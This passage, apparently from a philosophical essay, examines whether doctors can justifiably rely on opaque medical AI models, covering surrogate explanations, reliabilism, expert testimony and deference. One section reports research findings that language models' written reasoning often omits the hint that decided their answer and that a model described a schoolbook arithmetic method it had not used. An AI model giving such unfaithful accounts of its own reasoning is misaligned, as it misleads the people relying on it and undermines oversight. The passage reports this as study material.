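3. It fits a simple formula to those outputs, giving most weight to the copies that are most like the patient.
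4. It presents the factors that count for most in the formula as the reasons for the output.

An opaque model might calculate a patient's risk of dying as 5% plus 5 percentage points times the square of the difference between her temperature and 37 °C. The risk is then 5% at 37 °C, 10% at 38 °C, and 25% at either 35 °C or 39 °C. For a patient at 38 °C, the surrogate will be a straight line that rises by about 10 points per degree. The line is accurate near 38 °C, but at 35 °C it gives a risk of minus 20%. For a patient at 37 °C the line is flat, so according to the surrogate her temperature made no difference, even though her normal temperature is why the model gave her a low risk.

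Engineers use *fidelity* to mean how closely a surrogate matches the opaque model. Lim and colleagues count a model as transparent only if its surrogate has high fidelity, and they accept that such a surrogate may not exist for any opaque model worth using.

### Whether an approximate explanation is worth having

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that when the stakes are high, people should use interpretable models instead of explaining opaque ones in this way. She says an explanation that matched the model completely would be the model, so nobody would need the original, and one that doesn't match completely is wrong somewhere. Boris Babic and colleagues (2021) call post-hoc explanations "fool's gold" because they offer a plausible story in place of the real reason. Hatherley and colleagues cite a 2018 finding that supports this criticism. Some methods produced reassuring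 explanations even for untrained models with random weights, which had learned nothing. Grote (2023), in *The Allure of Simplicity*, also thinks building interpretable models is the most promising response to opacity in medicine.

Hatherley and colleagues grant that post-hoc explanations only approximate what a model does, but deny that this makes the explanations useless. Scientists learn from idealised models that are false in detail. Doctors' accounts of how they reached a judgement are often inaccurate too, yet people rely on them. Hatherley and colleagues cite one experiment in which post-hoc explanations helped people predict how changing a model's input would change its output, and another in which heat maps made radiologists more accurate.

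Rudin's argument proves less than it seems to. A city map is useful because it leaves things out, and an explanation with as many parts as the model would help nobody. But someone who uses a map knows roughly what it omits, and a physicist who ignores friction can say when friction will matter. A doctor using a surrogate usually can't tell where it stops matching the model, so she doesn't know when to stop relying on it.

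Hatherley and colleagues give the example of a manager who turns down a proposal, saying there is no money, when in fact he fears that it would change his job. Lack of money may be a good reason to turn it down, but if the money turns up, he will still refuse, and anyone who believed him will be surprised. Likewise, a post-hoc explanation can offer a doctor good medical grounds for a decision and still mislead her about what the model will do with the next patient. The critics seem right that these methods often fail to show why a model gave its output, but the defence is right that they can still be useful, provided someone has tested how well they predict the model's behaviour.

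### When a language model gives its own reasons

A doctor can ask a language model for its reasons and get a fluent answer, but that answer may not match the calculation that produced the recommendation. The model generates the answer through the same opaque process.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic tested whether a model's written reasoning reveals what decided its answer. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint about the answer, such as a remark that a professor favoured option A. When the hint led a model to switch to the suggested answer, they checked whether the hint appeared in its written reasoning. It appeared 25% of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek R1. Newer models have since replaced both, so the percentages may be out of date, but they show that a clear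 chain of reasoning can leave out what decided the answer.

Another Anthropic team, led by Jack Lindsey, compared a model's explanation of its arithmetic with its internal calculations in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). When Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, one part of the calculation estimated the total while another worked out the last digit. When asked how it got 95, the model described the method taught in school, adding the units and carrying the one, rather than the method it had used.

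A doctor can still use such reasons. If a language model recommends a scan and cites a drop in the patient's blood count, she can check the blood count and judge whether it calls for a scan. If it does, she has a medical reason for the scan that doesn't depend on the model. But she can't conclude that the model would have recommended something else if the blood count had been normal.

### Whether "no one can" means "not yet"

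Lindsey's team also found a case in which a model's internal activity made medical sense. They described to the model a pregnant woman with high blood pressure, pain under the ribs and abnormal liver tests, and asked which other symptom to check for. The model suggested disturbed vision. Neither the question nor the answer named pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that fits all these signs, but the team found internal activity that corresponded to it. When they suppressed that activity, the model suggested a different symptom. This is better evidence than a heat map, because they changed the supposed reason and saw the answer change. However, they reported that their method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the questions they tried, and even then it captured only part of what the model was doing.

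Saying that no one can explain a model's result partly means that no one can explain it yet. People may never be able to follow every calculation in a large model, but they have already found some of the cues that particular models use, and they may find more. A patient who has to decide this week, though, can't use an explanation that researchers might find in five years.

Researchers may also find the cue a model uses without learning why it goes with the outcome. Lim and colleagues describe a model that predicted outcomes for cardiac arrest patients treated with a machine that circulates and oxygenates the blood. In one group of patients, the prediction was linked to creatinine, a waste product that the kidneys remove. Researchers then developed a new score that includes creatinine, to help decide who should get the treatment. Doctors can calculate the score and see exactly how creatinine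 affects it, but someone still has to find out why creatinine goes with the outcome.

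## Whether a good record is enough to justify acceptance

A hospital that can't explain its collapsed-lung model can still count how often the model has been right. Some philosophers hold a view called *reliabilism*, which says that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it, whether that process is a machine or a person's own eyesight. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008) traces the standard version to a 1979 paper by Alvin Goldman. Goldman noticed that wishful thinking, guesswork and hasty generalisation often lead to false beliefs, while sight, memory and good reasoning mostly lead to true ones. He proposed that this difference is why we call some beliefs justified and others not. He didn't say exactly what share of a process's beliefs must be true, but it has to be well above half.

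In its simplest form, the theory doesn't require the believer to know that the process is reliable, let alone why. A child who sees a dog through the window is justified in believing there is a dog, though she has never tested her eyesight and knows nothing about retinas. If the same is true of models, a doctor could be justified in believing a reliable model's output even if nobody could explain it.

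### A reliable source and evidence that it is reliable

Laurence BonJour objected to simple reliabilism in 1980 with the story of Norman, whose clairvoyant hunches are always right. Norman has never checked them, and he has no evidence for or against his having such a power. One of these hunches leads him to believe that the US president is in New York. Since a reliable process produced this belief, simple reliabilism implies that it is justified.

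BonJour thought Norman's belief about the president's location was "epistemically irrational and irresponsible", and Beddor (2026) sets out BonJour's reasoning in *Reliabilism and its Rivals*. If Norman thinks he is clairvoyant, he has no grounds for thinking so. If he doesn't, then as far as he can tell he has no way of knowing where the president is, and he should give up the belief.

Keith Lehrer told a similar story in 1990 about a man called Truetemp. During brain surgery, a doctor secretly gives Truetemp an implant that measures the surrounding temperature and produces accurate thoughts about it in his mind. Truetemp has no idea where these thoughts come from. Lehrer concluded that Truetemp doesn't know the temperature, even though he is right about it.

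People tend to judge the chicken-sexer more favourably. In this example, also popular with philosophers, she sorts day-old chicks into males and females. In the usual story, sexers are nearly always right but can't say how they do it. (Real ones can say more, because their trainers teach them what to look for.) A farmer can count the mistakes once the chicks grow up. If the sexer got 980 of the last 1,000 chicks right, the farmer has a good reason to accept how she sorts the next box.

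| Who relies on what | Is the source reliable? | Does the user have evidence of that? | Can anyone explain how it works? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Norman on his clairvoyance | Yes | No | No |
| Truetemp on his implant | Yes | No | Yes, the surgeon |
| The farmer on the sexer | Yes | Yes | No |
| A doctor on an opaque model that passed a good test | Yes, for cases like those in the test | Yes, if she knows about the test | No |

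Truetemp's surgeon could explain Truetemp's thoughts about the temperature, but that doesn't help Truetemp, who doesn't know about the device. The farmer has no explanation and doesn't seem to need one. Norman and Truetemp lack evidence that their sources are reliable. A doctor who knows that her model did well in a good test has such evidence, so she is in the farmer's position. If she never asks whether anyone has tested it, she is closer to Norman, even if the model happens to be excellent.

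Some philosophers reject BonJour's verdict on Norman. In *BonJour, Externalism and the Regress Problem*, Zalabardo argues that it relies on a highly questionable idea of what it takes to be rational and responsible. Goldman suggested that people keep mental lists of the processes they trust and distrust, and that Norman's belief seems unjustified because clairvoyance resembles ones they distrust, such as extra-sensory perception. A doctor who has to choose whether to operate doesn't need to settle what makes Norman's belief justified or unjustified, but she does need some evidence of a model's reliability before she can take it into account.

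That evidence can't come from the model alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes Roxanne, a driver invented by Jonathan Vogel, who believes her fuel gauge without ever having checked it. Whenever it reads "full", she concludes that the tank is full, and therefore that the gauge was right. After many such readings, she decides that the gauge is reliable. She would have decided the same if it had been stuck on "full", so her readings are no evidence that it is reliable. A hospital would make nearly the same mistake if radiologists saw the model's flag before deciding whether a lung had collapsed, and the hospital then counted each agreement as a success for the model.

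### Computational reliabilism

*Grounds for trust* (Durán and Formanek, 2018) adapts reliabilism to computer simulations, which go through far too many steps for anyone to check. Under its theory, *computational reliabilism*, someone is justified in believing a simulation's result if the simulation is reliable. Unlike in Goldman's theory, anyone who thinks that a method for establishing reliability is itself reliable must also give reasons for thinking so.

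This keeps scientists out of Norman's position, but it also starts a chain of checks. For example, some simulations depend on random numbers, so someone has to check that the program supplying them works properly, and then ask how reliable that check is. Durán and Formanek admit that they can't say where the chain ends.

They list four sources of evidence that a simulation is reliable:

- *Verification and validation.* Verification checks that the program solves its equations correctly. Validation compares its results with measurements of the real world.
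- *Robustness analysis.* Researchers build several different models and see whether they give the same result. If they do, the result is less likely to be a quirk of one model.
- *A history of successes and failures* with earlier programs and methods.
- *Expert knowledge*, meaning the judgement of specialists in the field.

Durán and Formanek regard expert judgement as fairly weak evidence because it can be idiosyncratic. They consider verification and validation stronger, but offer no way to measure the difference. As an example of robustness analysis, they describe a comparison of two simulations of a flu-like epidemic in Italy, one that followed simulated individuals and one that modelled whole populations linked by travel. Agreement between two such different models is stronger evidence than agreement between two models trained on the same chest X-rays, for example, which might both be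 responding to treatment tubes.

In *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, Durán and Jongsma (2021) apply the theory to medicine. They imagine a program called dose-AI that calculates chemotherapy doses. In their view, dose-AI's reliability justifies hospital staff in believing that a dose is right, even though the staff can't follow how the program arrived at it. They don't think a post-hoc explanation could replace evidence of reliability, because the software that produces the explanation is opaque too, and staff would need a reason to trust it.

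Durán and Jongsma argue that a justified belief in a result is necessary for acting on it but not sufficient, so it doesn't settle whether staff should give the dose. Suppose a model detects a raised risk of sepsis, a life-threatening infection, in a premature baby. One doctor gives antibiotics at once to prevent it, while another waits for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects and the baby may never become infected. Both doctors believe the model, and both are putting safety first. Durán and Jongsma conclude that people still have to deliberate about what to do, using medical expertise and the patient's values.

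### Hidden values, users and stakes

It can be hard to separate what to believe from what to do. Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021) point out in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms* that a model that seems only to diagnose may contain somebody's idea of a normal body. A recommendation of chemotherapy may depend on a judgement about how much pain a longer life is worth. When the model is opaque, the doctor and patient have little chance of discovering these judgements.

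A good record isn't enough if the test's right answers don't reflect what the patient values. If the people who prepared the test counted the treatment that prolonged life most as the right answer, a model could get every case right and still be wrong for someone who cares more about avoiding pain. Durán and Jongsma suggest that a program should rank several suitable treatments, with information about risks and side effects, so that the patient can choose. This would help, but someone would still have to decide what to rank the treatments by.

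Véliz and colleagues also noticed an apparent contradiction about transparency, which here means some insight into how a model works. Durán and Jongsma say that computational reliabilism doesn't require transparency, but they also call transparency "necessary, although not sufficient" for establishing that a model is reliable. In *Response to our reviewers* (2021), they describe their theory as a genuine alternative to transparency but don't discuss the sentence that calls it necessary. They would do better to drop that sentence, because if insight were necessary, the farmer could not have good evidence that the sexer is reliable, however many chicks he had counted.

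Durán and Jongsma also say in their response that more indicators can be added to the list, and that different indicators support different degrees of trust. Another commentator, Thomas Grote, had discussed measuring the uncertainty of each model output, and they accept this as a further indicator to use alongside others. This flexibility makes their theory harder to refute, but it leaves a hospital with no guidance on how much evidence is enough.

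Schmidt and Blatt argue that whether a good record is enough depends on what is at stake. A model may be right often enough to justify a second scan but not surgery. They also argue that reliability belongs to a person and a computer together. In their example, a robot's screen reads "door, 100%". A novice may take this as certain, while someone who knows the system's limits will be more careful, so the same output can lead to reliable beliefs in one person and unreliable beliefs in another. Véliz and colleagues warn that people tend to trust automated systems too much. Testing the software by itself won't reveal this tendency or the differences between users.

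Most doctors and patients can't assess this evidence themselves, so Schmidt and Blatt want independent certifiers to do it. The certifiers would have access to the developers' main design choices and the problems the developers expect. They wouldn't need to explain individual outputs, but they would need some idea of how the system could go wrong.

### Rare but serious errors

An overall success rate treats all mistakes alike, even if one is trivial and another kills someone. Paul Humphreys, who gave the standard definition of epistemic opacity, argued in a 2020 talk that this is a serious problem for reliabilism. *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* (Durán 2025) reports his argument and responds to it. Humphreys thinks one terrible error can undermine our grounds for calling a system reliable, even if it barely changes the statistics. Suppose dose-AI has given the right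 dose to 9,990 of 10,000 patients, and all ten mistakes were harmless. If it gives the next patient a fatal dose, its success rate falls by only about a hundredth of a percentage point.

Durán gives a real example of such an error. In 1996 the Ariane 5 rocket broke up about 37 seconds after launch. Its engineers had reused software that had worked on Ariane 4. The software stored the rocket's horizontal velocity as a 16-bit whole number, which can't be larger than 32,767, and Ariane 5's value was too big.

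Durán thinks people can often keep treating a system as reliable after an error like this, depending on what went wrong. The error may have been a random glitch, which is very unlikely to happen again when someone reruns the program under similar conditions. If it does happen again, the fault is systematic.

Circumstances may also have changed, as they did for face-recognition systems when people began wearing masks. Durán advises users to suspend their trust until the old conditions return or engineers fix the system.

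Sometimes the evidence of reliability was flawed from the start. Durán cites a model that was supposed to recognise criminals from photographs of faces with about 95% accuracy, although it had no connection to any theory of crime. In such cases, people should adopt a better standard of reliability and give up beliefs that don't meet it.

Finally, a program may have a problem that nobody thought to test for. NarxCare, a program that scores patients' risk of misusing drugs, wrongly flagged a woman because her pets' prescriptions were under her name. For cases like hers, Durán relies on doctors, researchers and the public to question a program's outputs and overrule earlier judgements of its reliability.

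This is sensible advice, but much of it applies only after something has gone wrong, which is too late for the patient who got the fatal dose. Rerunning the program is also a weak test for many medical models. If the weights are fixed and the software uses no random numbers, the same scan will give the same output every time, so almost any mistake will be systematic. And users can't suspend their trust when circumstances change unless they notice the change and suspect it matters. Durán says his conditions probably won't cover every case.

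He also worries that Humphreys is asking for more than any theory of knowledge can provide. He seems right, since good surgeons sometimes make fatal mistakes too, and we don't conclude that they were never reliable. But Humphreys is right that a success rate doesn't measure how bad the failures are. A hospital should count serious errors separately, and it will need many cases to do so.

If a model makes a fatal error in a proportion *p* of cases, the chance that it makes none in *n* independent cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For small *p* this is roughly e^(−*pn*), which is about 5% when *pn* is 3. So if the true rate were 3/*n* or higher, the chance of seeing no fatal errors in *n* cases would be 5% or less. Statisticians therefore call 3/*n* the 95% upper bound on the fatal error rate when none have occurred in *n* cases.

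After 300 cases with no fatal errors, the hospital can rule out a fatal error rate above 1%. To rule out a rate above 1 in 10,000, it needs about 30,000 cases without a fatal error, which would take about four years at 20 patients a day. If one fatal error occurs, it needs about 47,000 cases in total. Someone also has to notice every fatal error, which may be difficult when the patients already have cancer.

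Some errors can be prevented without waiting for 30,000 cases. A pharmacist who knows the largest safe dose of a drug can have the software block anything above it. This requires her to know something about the drug, but not how dose-AI works.

### Why a record belongs to a population

Even 30,000 clean cases may tell a doctor little about her next patient if he is unlike the people in the test. As the earlier example of two hospitals showed, the chance that a flag is right, known as the *positive predictive value*, depends on how common the disease is. Here are the figures for a test with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity when doctors use it on 1,000 people in a screening programme and on 1,000 people in a specialist clinic:

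| | Screening programme | Specialist clinic |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People with the disease | 10 (1%) | 200 (20%) |
| Correct flags | 9 | 180 |
| False flags | 99 | 80 |
| Chance that a flag is right | 8% | 69% |
| Chance that an all-clear is right | 99.9% | 97% |

Doctors at the clinic might use the model for years and find that about two-thirds of its flags are right, but that record would mislead anyone who used the same model for screening. Its all-clears, however, will be right more often in screening than at the clinic.

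Philosophers call a version of this difficulty the *generality problem*. We can describe any process in broader or narrower terms, and its reliability depends on the description. A doctor in the screening programme who believes a flag is relying on a test that is right 90% of the time, but also on flags from a screening programme, which are right 8% of the time. We can't use reliabilism to judge whether her belief is justified until we know which description to use.

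The philosopher James Beebe proposes judging reliability over the broadest group of cases that no further statistically relevant fact would divide. Under this rule, the doctor should consider whether the output was a flag and where the patient came from, but not irrelevant facts such as what she herself is wearing. Critics reply that the rule may not always pick out a single group, or may narrow the group until reliability just means being right in this one case.

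In practice, doctors run out of patients long before that. In the collapsed-lung example, the model flagged only 8 of the 20 patients who had not yet had a tube put in. These are the right patients for judging how well the model finds untreated cases, but there are so few of them that its true sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from about 19% to 64%. The larger group gives a more precise estimate, but not of how well the model finds untreated cases.

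*Distribution shift* is a difference between the cases a model was tested on and the cases it is used on. One example is the move from the clinic to the screening programme, where the disease is rarer. A shift can also change how well the model distinguishes sick people from healthy ones. Durán and Jongsma note that Watson for Oncology, a program that recommends cancer treatments, was not equally reliable at hospitals in New York and Copenhagen.

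The patients can also change while the model stays in the same hospital. Véliz and colleagues imagine a model that estimates how serious a patient's cancer is. Some patients live near a toxic factory, and when their scans are unclear, the model rightly treats their postcode as a sign of serious disease. Five years later the factory has closed and the extra risk has gone, but the model still uses the postcode, and some patients have surgery they don't need. The unneeded operations are hard to notice because once a surgeon has removed a tumour, nobody can tell whether it would have stayed harmless.

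Véliz and colleagues say that only randomised trials can reveal such overtreatment, and that Durán and Jongsma's indicators cannot. Durán's 2025 paper counts clinical trials among the indicators of reliability, so the theory can accommodate this objection. But a trial that ended before the factory closed would have been misleading too, so the hospital would have to keep testing the model for as long as it was in use.

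### When the record is all there is

Suppose a doctor knows nothing about a model except how it did on 2,000 of her hospital's patients last year. People who hadn't seen its outputs established the right answers. If her next patient is similar to those patients, she is justified in expecting the model to do about as well for him as for them. She has the same kind of reason as the farmer, and it is a good one, certainly better than a neat account of how the model works that is unsupported by test results.

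But the record can't show her that the next patient is like the ones in the test. She can compare his age, his symptoms and the scanner with those in the test, but someone has to decide which differences are worth checking. Like the cook who moved to the mountains, they may overlook the one that matters. Even a partial explanation of what the model responds to can help, because it suggests which differences to check. Without one, the doctor has to rely more on new tests and keep to patients more like those already tested.

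If the test only compared the model's diagnoses with an expert panel's, she has grounds to accept a diagnosis but not to conclude that patients do better when their doctors use the model.

The man whose doctor is recommending exploratory surgery has heard that the model is at least as accurate as the best doctors. He could ask which patients this was true of, and how often surgeons found something they could treat when the model recommended an operation. If those patients were as ill as he is, with symptoms as puzzling, and surgeons found something treatable in 69% of them, he has good reason to accept that surgery would probably find something treatable in him. If the figures come from ordinary outpatients, he has much weaker reason to accept this. In either case, he would still have to decide whether the chance of finding something is worth the risk of an operation.

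## Whether relying on a model is like relying on an expert

If one of the best doctors in the country told the man to have surgery, he would probably take her word for it without following her reasoning. His own doctor says the model is at least as accurate as that leading doctor, so it may seem that he should accept its recommendation in the same way. Many philosophers who resist this idea accept that a model can be as accurate as a doctor. They worry that a model, unlike a doctor, can't answer for what it recommends.

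### Koskinen's argument that nobody can answer for the model

In *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science*, Inkeri Koskinen (2023) develops this worry for scientific research. She uses the philosopher Annette Baier's distinction between trust and reliance. A climber relies on her rope, but she trusts the partner who holds it. If the rope snaps, she is unlucky, but if her partner carelessly lets go, he has betrayed her. In this sense, we can only trust someone who is responsible for what they do.

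Her argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Scientists have to use results that they can't check themselves. This is acceptable only if they have good grounds to trust the people responsible for those results.
2. When scientists use an instrument that they don't understand, they are trusting its designers, who understand it and can answer for it.
3. An opaque model can't answer for anything.
4. No person fully understands how an opaque model works, so no person can fully answer for it either.
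5. Therefore scientists who rely on an opaque model have nobody to trust, and their reliance is blind.

Hardwig observes that researchers depend on evidence they haven't seen. Koskinen adds that they have to trust their colleagues' value judgements as well as their honesty and skill. Suppose a pathologist sorts 10,000 tissue samples into cancerous and healthy for a study. How she sorts the doubtful ones depends on whether she thinks a missed cancer is worse than a false alarm. Her colleagues can ask how she decided. If a model sorts the samples, its developers can say what cutoff score they chose for cancer, but not what makes a doubtful sample reach it.

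Koskinen also describes models making an error that no person would make. Tom Brown and colleagues designed a small, brightly coloured patch that makes image classifiers label almost any photograph containing it as a toaster. It isn't entirely clear why the patch works. Koskinen says a scientist would probably notice if her software called a seagull a toaster, but she might miss a less obvious error that matters just as much.

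Koskinen doubts that we can find the missing person by treating the scientist and her model as a single agent, the way some philosophers treat a person and his notebook as parts of one mind. A scientist who uses a microscope without thinking about it can stop and explain it to her colleagues, or find someone who can, but neither she nor the developers can explain an opaque model.

Koskinen concludes that philosophers have no account that fits both the way scientists use opaque models and the role of trust in science. She thinks computational reliabilism describes the practice well but doesn't address who is responsible. She doesn't tell scientists to stop using these models, and she sees no problem when a model only suggests a hypothesis that people then test by other means.

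### Trusting the people who tested it

Jakob Ortmann (2025), in *Of Opaque Oracles*, argues that scientists can acceptably rely on a system even if they have nobody to trust who understands it. His example is AlphaFold2, a Google DeepMind program that predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence of amino acids. He says scientists need compelling evidence that the program is reliable for their purpose, and trustworthy researchers who have tested it properly, but they don't need anyone who knows everything it learned in training.

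AlphaFold2 had an unusually good test in 2020, when DeepMind entered it in CASP. The contest's organisers give entrants the sequences of proteins whose shapes laboratories have measured but not yet published, and independent assessors compare the predictions with the measurements. AlphaFold2's median score was about 92 out of 100, and scientists informally regard 90 as comparable to a laboratory result. The assessors could vouch for the scoring even though they couldn't explain the predictions.

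So Ortmann still needs trust, but he places it in the people who test a program instead of people who understand it. This seems a good answer for proteins like those in the contest. But DeepMind has since released predictions for some 200 million proteins, and nobody has measured the structures of most of them. *The Epistemology of AI-driven Science* (2025) uses AlphaFold to present three claims that can't all be true: that AlphaFold produces scientific knowledge, that predictions alone are scientific knowledge only if they can be derived from established principles, and that scientific knowledge can't be strongly opaque. The paper rejects the third claim.

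A biologist who needs one of those shapes can still measure it in a laboratory before she relies on it. The man in the doctor's office can't check as easily, because he may have to undergo exploratory surgery to find out whether he needs it.

Philosophers disagree about whether a person can trust the model itself. Baron thinks we can appropriately trust an unexplainable system if we have a sound inductive basis, such as a good record, while Fan thinks its opacity rules this out. Robertson (2025), in *AI, Trust and Reliability*, argues that Baron's case is stronger than Fan allows. If trust requires someone who could betray us, as Baier thought, Fan is right however good the system's record is. But a patient mainly wants to know whether to act on the output, and he can ask that without deciding whether to call it trust.

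### Developers who answer for a model they don't understand

Uwe Peters (2024), in *Science Based on Artificial Intelligence Need not Pose a Social Epistemological Problem*, disputes a different step, that people must fully understand a model to take responsibility for it. He says it is enough that they can design, monitor and control it so that it follows accepted procedures and is reliable. He compares developers to the parents of a three-year-old. The parents often can't tell why their son acts as he does, and his brain is more complicated than any model, but they are responsible if he damages something.

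This example helps less than it seems to, because parents may have to pay for a window their son broke, but they can't vouch for his story that a fox broke it. Koskinen makes a similar distinction in a 2024 reply that Peters quotes. She says developers may be morally and legally responsible for a model without being able to take informed responsibility for its outputs.

Peters (2024), in *Living with Uncertainty*, answers that developers have this second kind of responsibility too. They choose the training data and the tests, and if they find that the model uses a feature it shouldn't, they can remove the feature and retrain the model. He wants scientific experts to help design the model and other specialists to validate it. He also asks for post-hoc explanations that are faithful enough for the purpose, though he admits that current methods may fall far short of this. Trust then comes in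 degrees, and an opaque model may deserve less of it than a human researcher. Peters also worries that Koskinen's view could let companies disclaim responsibility for a model by pointing out that nobody understands it.

Peters seems right that developers are responsible for a lot. If they advertise the collapsed-lung model's sensitivity of 88% without checking how the model does on untreated patients, they are at fault. But they can't answer for a cue that no sensible test would have revealed. Koskinen's argument therefore succeeds if scientists need someone who can answer for everything the model learned, but not if they need someone to answer only for how people built and tested it.

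### An instrument, a witness or something new

The kind of responsibility we should ask for depends partly on what kind of source a model is. Duede (2022), in *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence*, discusses deep learning models, which pass their input through many layers of calculation and include most of the opaque models in medicine. He accepts that scientists can be justified in relying on these models, but he doesn't think the justification can be the same as the one for relying on instruments or experts.

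Duede begins with instruments that work by physical causes. In a Geiger counter, a radioactive particle knocks an electron loose from a gas, that electron frees others, and the resulting charge sets off the counter. People can rely on such a process without understanding it. Astronomers used telescopes before anyone could properly explain how lenses magnify, and alchemists used litmus centuries before anyone knew about pH. They only needed to find out by experiment when their instruments worked. He thinks a deep learning model is different, because its output is just a calculation from its input, with no direct causal link to the world.

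Other instruments also calculate, such as a simulation of the planets. It goes through more steps than anyone could check, but people chose its equations and can defend its method of solving them. People also chose the training procedure for an opaque model, but nobody can state or defend the general rule that the trained model follows.

Duede agrees with Hardwig that a chain of trust in experts has to end with someone who can evaluate the reasons. Even if a model has reasons, nobody can evaluate them. He also thinks a good test score isn't enough by itself. Developers can often train several models that do equally well on a test but behave differently in use, and they may be unable to tell in advance which one will fail.

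Duede concludes that deep learning needs a new kind of justification, which he expects to come partly from experiments on the models themselves. In *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, Ian Bell stays closer to the comparison with people and treats AI systems as testifiers, or witnesses. He notes that we have to choose among AI "pseudoexperts" much as we choose among human experts, but that most of our vocabulary for doing so was made for humans.

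Duede's contrast with the telescope may be too sharp. A collapsed lung changes the X-ray, and the X-ray changes the model's output, so there is a causal chain here too. The difference is how widely we can expect the chain to hold. Mercury expands with heat in every hospital, but the output of a model that responds to treatment tubes depends on what doctors have already done to the patient. If researchers showed that a model responded only to the edge of the lung, a doctor could treat it much more like an early telescope. So the way we should classify a model may change as people learn more about it.

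### The testimony gap

*The Testimony Gap* (Sparrow and Flenady, 2025) argues that a machine can't be a witness at all. It builds on the philosopher Robert Brandom's view that asserting something is an act for which the speaker is responsible. A speaker who says that a ball is red is also committed to its being coloured and not green. She should defend the claim if people challenge it, and act as if it were true. Brandom imagines a two-year-old who announces that the house is on fire but has no idea that he ought to leave, and so hasn't really made the claim.

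Brandom also describes a parrot that reliably squawks "That is red!" at red things. Someone who knows this can infer from a squawk that something red is nearby, as she could from a light meter. But the parrot hasn't told her anything. Sparrow and Flenady think an AI model's output is like the squawk. They argue that since a machine can't be responsible for a claim, its output is no reason to believe anything unless a person vouches for it. They call this the *testimony gap*, and say we rarely notice it because someone has usually vouched for a machine before we use it.

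Sparrow and Flenady can deny that a machine's output is a reason for belief and still agree that it is evidence. When a smoke alarm goes off, people in the building have a reason to leave even if nobody vouches for the alarm. Someone who knows that alarms go with fires can conclude that there is a fire, but she then has to defend that conclusion herself. On this reading, a model's record still has value despite the testimony gap, but "the computer said so" can at most excuse a doctor for what she told her patient, without justifying it.

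A person who vouches for a model doesn't have to explain it. Sparrow and Flenady allow that it may be enough that she has seen the model work reliably over time and that her peers respect her judgement. They add that people who rely on a model should be able to assess what others infer from its outputs. If a hospital starts treating a high risk score as a reason to refuse an operation, somebody should defend that use, even if the score is accurate.

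They also warn against making someone vouch for a model who isn't in a position to do so. If a junior doctor has to sign off on each recommendation without access to the tests, her approval only appears to close the gap.

### Deferring to a more accurate model

A doctor who accepts that her model is reliable still has to decide what to do when she disagrees with it. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, considers the view that she should set her own reasons aside and adopt the model's answer. The best argument for this comes from Joseph Raz and Linda Zagzebski, who wrote about human authorities. They argue that if a source is right more often than you are, you will be right less often if you mix your own opinion with its answers than if you adopt its answers alone.

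Suppose that on some yes-or-no question the model is right 90% of the time and the doctor 80%, and that they make their mistakes independently. Out of 100 patients, we should expect:

| | Doctor right | Doctor wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Model right** | 72 | 18 |
| **Model wrong** | 8 | 2 |

The doctor and the model disagree about 26 patients, and the model is right about 18 of them. If the doctor always defers to the model, she gets 90 patients right. If she settles each disagreement by tossing a coin, she gets 85 right on average, and if she always follows her own opinion, she gets 80.

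But she may be able to tell which disagreements she is likely to be right about. Suppose she overrules the model only when she knows something unusual about the patient, which happens five times, and she is right in four of them. She now gets 93 patients right, more than either she or the model would alone. Overruling the model helps if she is right more than half the times she does it. She can meet this condition even if she is less accurate than the model overall, but she shouldn't assume that she meets it just because she feels sure.

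Lange rejects complete deference, partly because he thinks users will come to see an accurate model as infallible and assume it already accounts for whatever they know. He adds that human experts hesitate or contradict themselves, which alerts us to possible mistakes, while AI systems give no such signs. Some systems do, such as AlphaFold2, which gives a confidence score for each part of a prediction. But a doctor who sees only "surgery recommended" gets no warning that the recommendation might be wrong.

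On Lange's own view, the output of a system with a proven advantage is a strong reason to add to the doctor's other reasons. She should normally defer, but should hold back in four situations:

- The question is outside the area in which people have validated the model.
- There is evidence that the model is biased or keeps making the same kind of error.
- A person or another model of comparable reliability disagrees.
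- She has a reason of her own that the model plausibly didn't consider.

For example, the man might mention that his symptoms began the day after he started taking a herbal remedy. If his doctor never entered this, she knows the model didn't use it, and she can add it and see whether the recommendation changes. If she did enter it, she may not be able to tell whether an opaque model gave the remedy its proper weight or no weight, even after comparing the outputs. Lange's last condition is therefore hardest to apply to opaque models, which are the ones where doctors need it most.

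Lange thinks few current systems meet his standard for deference, which includes sustained accuracy, continuing checks and some way for users to notice when they should not defer. He thinks narrow medical imaging systems come close if they have been through rigorous clinical validation.

### When dependence becomes harmful

A doctor who defers often may lose the skill she needs to notice exceptions. Lange calls this *expertise atrophy*. Suppose that after some years of deferring, the doctor in the example is right only 70% of the time on her own. She and the model now disagree about 34 patients in every 100, and she is right about only 7 of them, compared with 8 out of 26 before. She now has a better reason to defer than she had at the start, so she will get even less practice.

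Even if each decision to defer is sensible, the hospital may end up with nobody who can tell when the model is failing. This matters little while the model keeps working as it did in the tests. But after a distribution shift, the doctors would have to notice that something was wrong, and by then they might not be able to. Lange hopes that his view will keep doctors in practice, because they have to watch for reasons not to defer, but this will work only if they actually look for them. As a precaution, doctors could write down their own diagnosis in some cases before they see the model's.

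Dependence can also harm a patient by leading her doctor to give less weight to what she says. The woman whom NarxCare flagged because of her pets' prescriptions could easily have explained the mistake. A doctor who had replaced his own reasons with the score would have disregarded her explanation. Under Lange's rules, he should treat it as something the program plausibly didn't consider.

### Experts who can't say what drove their judgement

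One might reply that doctors are opaque too. An experienced doctor may suspect that a patient is seriously ill before she can say why, and the reasons she gives later may not be what prompted her suspicion. Peters uses this point against Koskinen, arguing that if we could trust only people whose thinking was fully transparent, we couldn't trust any scientist, because researchers don't know everything that influences their own conclusions.

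Koskinen had anticipated the comparison. She accepts that minds are opaque, but says that scientists justify their conclusions with evidence and arguments that others can examine, not with their hidden mental processes. The evidence and arguments may have nothing to do with how the scientists first reached those conclusions. A historian, for example, doesn't ask readers to believe something because he remembers it, since everyone knows that memory can fail.

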